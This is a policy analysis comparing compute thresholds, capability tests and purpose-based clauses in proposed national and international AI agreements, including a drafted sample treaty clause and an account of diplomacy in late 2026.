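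Of the four, measured capability is the best for dangers that nobody planned. Heim and Koessler rejected it as a first filter because developers need to know which rules apply before they train a model, and capability can't be tested until a model exists. By the time a model fails a test, its weights exist and someone can steal them. Testing copies saved during training shortens this delay. Passing a test is only partial reassurance, since later users may make the model more capable by fine-tuning it or giving it more time on each question.

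The absence of safeguards is a more useful criterion for deciding whether to release a model than whether to train it. Even for release decisions, a government and a developer can disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

### Where a purpose test would help

A purpose test would help most with small specialised models and with fine-tuning or distillation for a known weapons project. If a cloud provider learns that a customer is training a toxin-design model for a military laboratory, the size of the job matters little, whether it takes 10^22 operations or 10^26. A compute threshold could cover such jobs only by also covering thousands of harmless ones. But if the job fits on a single server that the laboratory already owns, no cloud provider is involved, and the company that sold the server probably knew nothing about the job.

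When a model needs heavy computing at the time of use, the test would have to apply to whoever runs the model. A company that answers customers' questions on its own machines can check those questions for signs of weapons work, but a chip seller never sees them. If a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, nobody else can check the questions.

Algorithmic progress is harder to deal with. As training gets cheaper, a rule about weapons purposes would still apply to a developer with a known weapons client, but not to an ordinary company whose cheaper model turns out to be dangerous, because that company had no forbidden purpose. Regulators would need capability tests for such models and some way to decide which of a growing number of developers must run them. Training compute could still serve as that filter for a while if regulators kept lowering the threshold, but each reduction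 would mean testing more harmless models.

A purpose test would also not help to find a hidden data centre, because its operator already knows what the training is for and does not intend to apply for a licence.

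## Purpose-based clauses in an international AI agreement

Governments may also hide data centres from their rivals, and national licensing rules cannot prevent this. Researchers and campaigners have therefore drafted international agreements under which states would check on one another. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four would ban training above a numerical threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The proposals also differ on whether the purpose of the training matters.

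### Compute limits backed by a purpose clause

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have access to all the code and training data. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) kept these thresholds.

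Article I of the draft forbids members to develop superintelligence, or seek to, "by any means". On its face this covers training runs of any size, so it could act as a backstop to the limits. Article II works in the opposite direction to an export catch-all, which requires a licence when the purpose is forbidden. Under Article II, training that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors who found a secret run of 10^25 operations would not have to prove the developer's intent.

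The presumption doesn't help below the limits, where a purpose test would matter most. Members may train with fewer than 10^22 operations without oversight, so a state that suspected a rival of seeking superintelligence through small experiments would have to prove it. The draft targets only superintelligence, so a weapons laboratory could train a small toxin-design model without breaching it, though the chemical and biological weapons treaties would still apply.

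Elsewhere in the draft, purpose mostly creates exceptions. A technical body could permit larger runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Restrictions on research would cover work that materially advances towards superintelligence, but not applied work such as drug discovery.

*The Closing Window* starts from the same limits and adds purpose-based rules only if someone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Members would then have to monitor how people use AI, including on small clusters, for example to detect work on biological weapons. The paper warns that this could prove "prohibitively difficult" and that avoiding such training would be far less burdensome.

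### General prohibitions

Others start with a ban on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, called for one by international treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) and again in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled an American bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

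These bans cover a kind of AI defined by what it can do, so a developer's purpose matters only if the law also forbids attempts. The treaty text that Miotti helped write used numerical thresholds. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a Moratorium Threshold, above which states would not develop AI, and a lower Danger Threshold, above which they would regulate it. The published treaty text set these at 10^24 and 10^21 operations.

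The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, comes closer to a ban by purpose. Its suggested red lines include letting AI control nuclear weapons and using it to develop weapons of mass destruction. The campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this approach partly to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any level. Yet the campaign also wants its red lines to be clear and verifiable, which is hard when they depend on purpose. A treaty on the chemical weapons model would ban certain purposes and use compute thresholds only to decide who must report. Few, if any, published drafts take that form.

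### Triggers based on companies and capabilities

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules on uses can burden industry as much as rules on models, and often more. They preferred to regulate companies that meet a trigger, such as a level of spending on AI research. California's 2025 frontier AI law partly does this. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company trigger gives regulators a short list of firms to supervise, but it would not cover a small laboratory working on toxins.

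Other proposals rely on an assessment of the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues, proposes a treaty that would place models above a compute threshold under oversight. Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, writes in its summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, that a pause would follow if government AI safety institutes found that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable.

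In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading laboratories should limit how far their systems surpass people and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict capability before training.

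| Proposal | Trigger | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 | Compute, with a presumed purpose |
| Miotti and Wasil | Regulation above 10^21; ban above 10^24 | Compute |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Oversight above a compute threshold; pause if institutes find the risk unacceptable | Compute, then expert judgement |
| OpenAI's proposal | Each new capability threshold | Capability |
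| California's law | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Compute and company size |

### Objections to open-ended clauses

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits avoid "disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language". Their example is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could disagree about the size of an explosion, but nobody had to judge whether the test was aggressive.

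Critics of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar complaint about domestic law, since the letter set no standard that another developer could follow. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concluded that the government needs options between those two extremes. The problem would be worse between rival states. An American company could at least sue the Commerce Department, but a government that thought a rival was misusing a vague clause might leave the agreement.

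Numerical thresholds are partly arbitrary too. Those in the four bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list span a factor of a thousand, and Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses. But once the parties agree on a number, they all know what it is. A purpose clause can offer some of that certainty through a short list of forbidden purposes, a deadline for each step and an automatic end to any suspension that the accuser cannot support.

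### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already combines a compute threshold with official discretion. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception.

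Below the presumption, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, including how well the model learns new tasks and how autonomously it works;
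- its reach, including the number of registered users.

The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. After designation, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

This power could cover a model that a developer trained with little compute by using distillation or better algorithms. None of its criteria concerns the purpose that the developer or its customers intend for the model. The power also does little about small specialised models. A toxin-design tool for one laboratory, for example, has few users and is probably not a general-purpose model.

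Designation is easier for the Commission than it would be for an international body, because the Commission can demand documents from a company and fine it. An international body would have to persuade a government to hand over the same documents, perhaps about a project the government is paying for.

### Supplying others and restraining oneself

Export catch-alls restrict what a country's companies supply abroad. The government that enforces the rule usually wants the foreign weapons programmes it targets to fail, and its own forces lose nothing when it refuses a licence. An AI agreement would also restrict its parties' own training, so the official who received a report about a suspicious project might work for the government that ordered the project.

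*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes institutions including one to harmonise and monitor countries' domestic rules on AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would build on export controls to limit the spread of advanced chips.

A conventional catch-all would work well for the agreement's controls on supply. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have members deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. A list of such equipment would have gaps, which members could cover by requiring a licence for any unlisted item that an exporter knew was going to a secret chip factory. Governments already have the officials and legal definitions needed to apply such a rule.

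Restraining a party's own conduct requires giving another state a say. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this through challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council's members vote against them. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the convention's, but theirs require consensus in a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites.

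### Why a ban on "military use" would be too broad

Armed forces use AI for many tasks, including translating documents, planning repairs and sorting satellite images. A clause against "military use" would ban all of them, and few major powers would sign it. A treaty also could not define the forbidden military uses by a single harmful property, as it could with the toxicity of a chemical, because the skill that helps a model schedule lorry repairs also helps it plan an attack. An agreement would therefore have to list the forbidden uses.

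Even that list would need careful drafting. A ban on using AI for nuclear weapons would affect the laboratories that maintain the American, Chinese and Russian arsenals. Those governments would more readily accept a ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

Another solution would be to exempt armed forces altogether. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Scher and colleagues do not exempt armed forces, but they would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, and they admit that other members might find this unfair. A commenter in the forum thread *International treaty for global compute caps* opposed exempting even an international research consortium, arguing that it does not matter who builds such AI if nobody knows how to build it safely.

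This argument is convincing for loss of control, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whatever its builders wanted. It is weaker for misuse, because a model that a defence ministry builds for translation poses very different risks from one it builds for work on nerve agents.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any of the drafts. It assumes an agreement that already has compute limits, a joint technical body and a governing council.

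1. No party shall train, adapt or run an AI model of any size to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to help a state or group without nuclear weapons acquire them. No party shall allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
2. A company or public body that knows of such a purpose, or is aware of a high probability of it, shall stop the work and tell its government within three days.
3. Developers shall test every model trained with more than 10^22 operations for an agreed list of dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the agreed mark, paragraph 2 applies whatever its purpose, and work may resume once the government has approved safeguards.
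4. A party with credible evidence may notify another that a project is or may be within this clause. The other party shall suspend the project and reply within five days. The suspension ends after 30 days unless the council extends it.
5. A party that stops a project shall report it to the technical body. No other party shall allow an essentially identical project without first consulting the party that stopped it.
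6. If the reply does not settle the matter, the notifying party may demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. In a dispute about capability, each side shall choose a testing institute, and the two shall repeat the test together.
7. Other military uses remain lawful, but no site is exempt because of its owner.

The definition of knowledge comes from US export law, the words "is or may be" from the European catch-all, and the duty to consult from the no-undercut rules. The five-day reply follows Scher and colleagues, who also let their technical body make urgent rule changes that lapse after thirty days. Without a time limit on suspensions, a party could use notices to hold up a rival's projects for months. A yearly cap on notices would also help, similar to Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

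### Testing the clause on three cases

In the first case, a weapons laboratory trains a toxin-design model with 5 × 10^21 operations. In the second, an army adopts a general-purpose model that a company trained for ordinary customers. In the third, a company trains a programming assistant and finds that the assistant can break into well-defended networks.

| | Small run for a weapons laboratory | General model adopted by an army | Unexpected capability |
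|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know | The laboratory, or a cloud provider that learns of its work | The army unit; the developer too, if it hosts the model | The developer, after the required tests |
| Who may inform | The provider, a whistleblower or another party | The developer, a whistleblower or another party | The developer, its staff or outside testers |
| Evidence shared | The client's identity, chip-hours and type of data | The user and the type of task; inspectors alone see classified records | Test methods and scores, but no weights or working attack code |
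| How parties match refusals | Same client and purpose | Same user and purpose, whichever model it wants | Same capability at a similar score |
| How they settle disputes | Reply, then inspection | Reply, then inspection of selected records | Joint repeat of the test |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so the weapons laboratory's run would take less than four days. At $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $2,800, too little to make most cloud providers look closely at the customer. The run could finish before a government had to reply to a notice. The clause could still stop the next run, and it would oblige the government to act against the laboratory and the finished model.

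This assumes the laboratory is working against its government's wishes. If the government ordered the work, reporting it to the government achieves nothing. Other parties would depend on their spies or a whistleblower to learn of it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers asylum and void any contract that forbade them to speak. Inspectors might then find the model, but the laboratory could say it was for research on antidotes.

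The army may lawfully use its general model for translation or logistics under paragraph 7. The clause applies only if a unit starts using the model to design a nerve agent, so the duty has to cover running a model as well as training it. The developer could notice this use only if it hosts the model.

Refusals are also harder to match for AI models than for goods. Two governments can compare the specifications of a pump, but an army that loses access to one general model can use another for the same job. The parties would therefore have to compare users and purposes, which is the information intelligence services least like to share. They would probably demand an exception for sensitive information, like the one in EU law, and use it often.

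Purpose would also be difficult to prove. Officials can judge whether a stock of nerve agent is too large for its stated purpose, but they can't judge a model by quantity, because one copy can serve both a defensive project and an offensive one. Inspectors could check which questions a unit asked the model, and how many, but only if the unit had kept honest records.

In the programming assistant case, nobody had a forbidden purpose, so paragraph 1 does not apply. Scher and colleagues note a similar gap in the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people but does not try to prevent anyone from making one by accident. Paragraph 3 of the sample clause fills the gap with a compulsory capability test. The test is compulsory because a developer required to report only what it knows would have a reason not to test.

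The test would burden many developers, since 10^22 operations is a small run by current standards, and it would still miss dangerous models below that size. A ministry that learned of a new hacking tool might also be tempted to classify it for its own use instead of reporting it, and other parties might not find out until someone used it. Repeating the test jointly could settle whether the model has the capability, but only after someone has disclosed that the model exists.

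### The diplomacy of late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a rule would restrict how AI is used and would bind both countries' own forces. But according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In September, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments could use such a channel for notices like those in paragraph 4, but they would first have to agree on what a notice obliges the other side to do.

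Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. A purpose clause added to the text would have no compute limit to support.

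On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave member states a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about incidents and near misses. These ideas would support the capability test in the sample clause more than its ban on purposes. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he also called for action against weapons that make autonomous decisions, which was the closest he came to a rule on use.

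The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give countries basic access to computing power. Countries with few chips may well ask for similar help in return for accepting limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.
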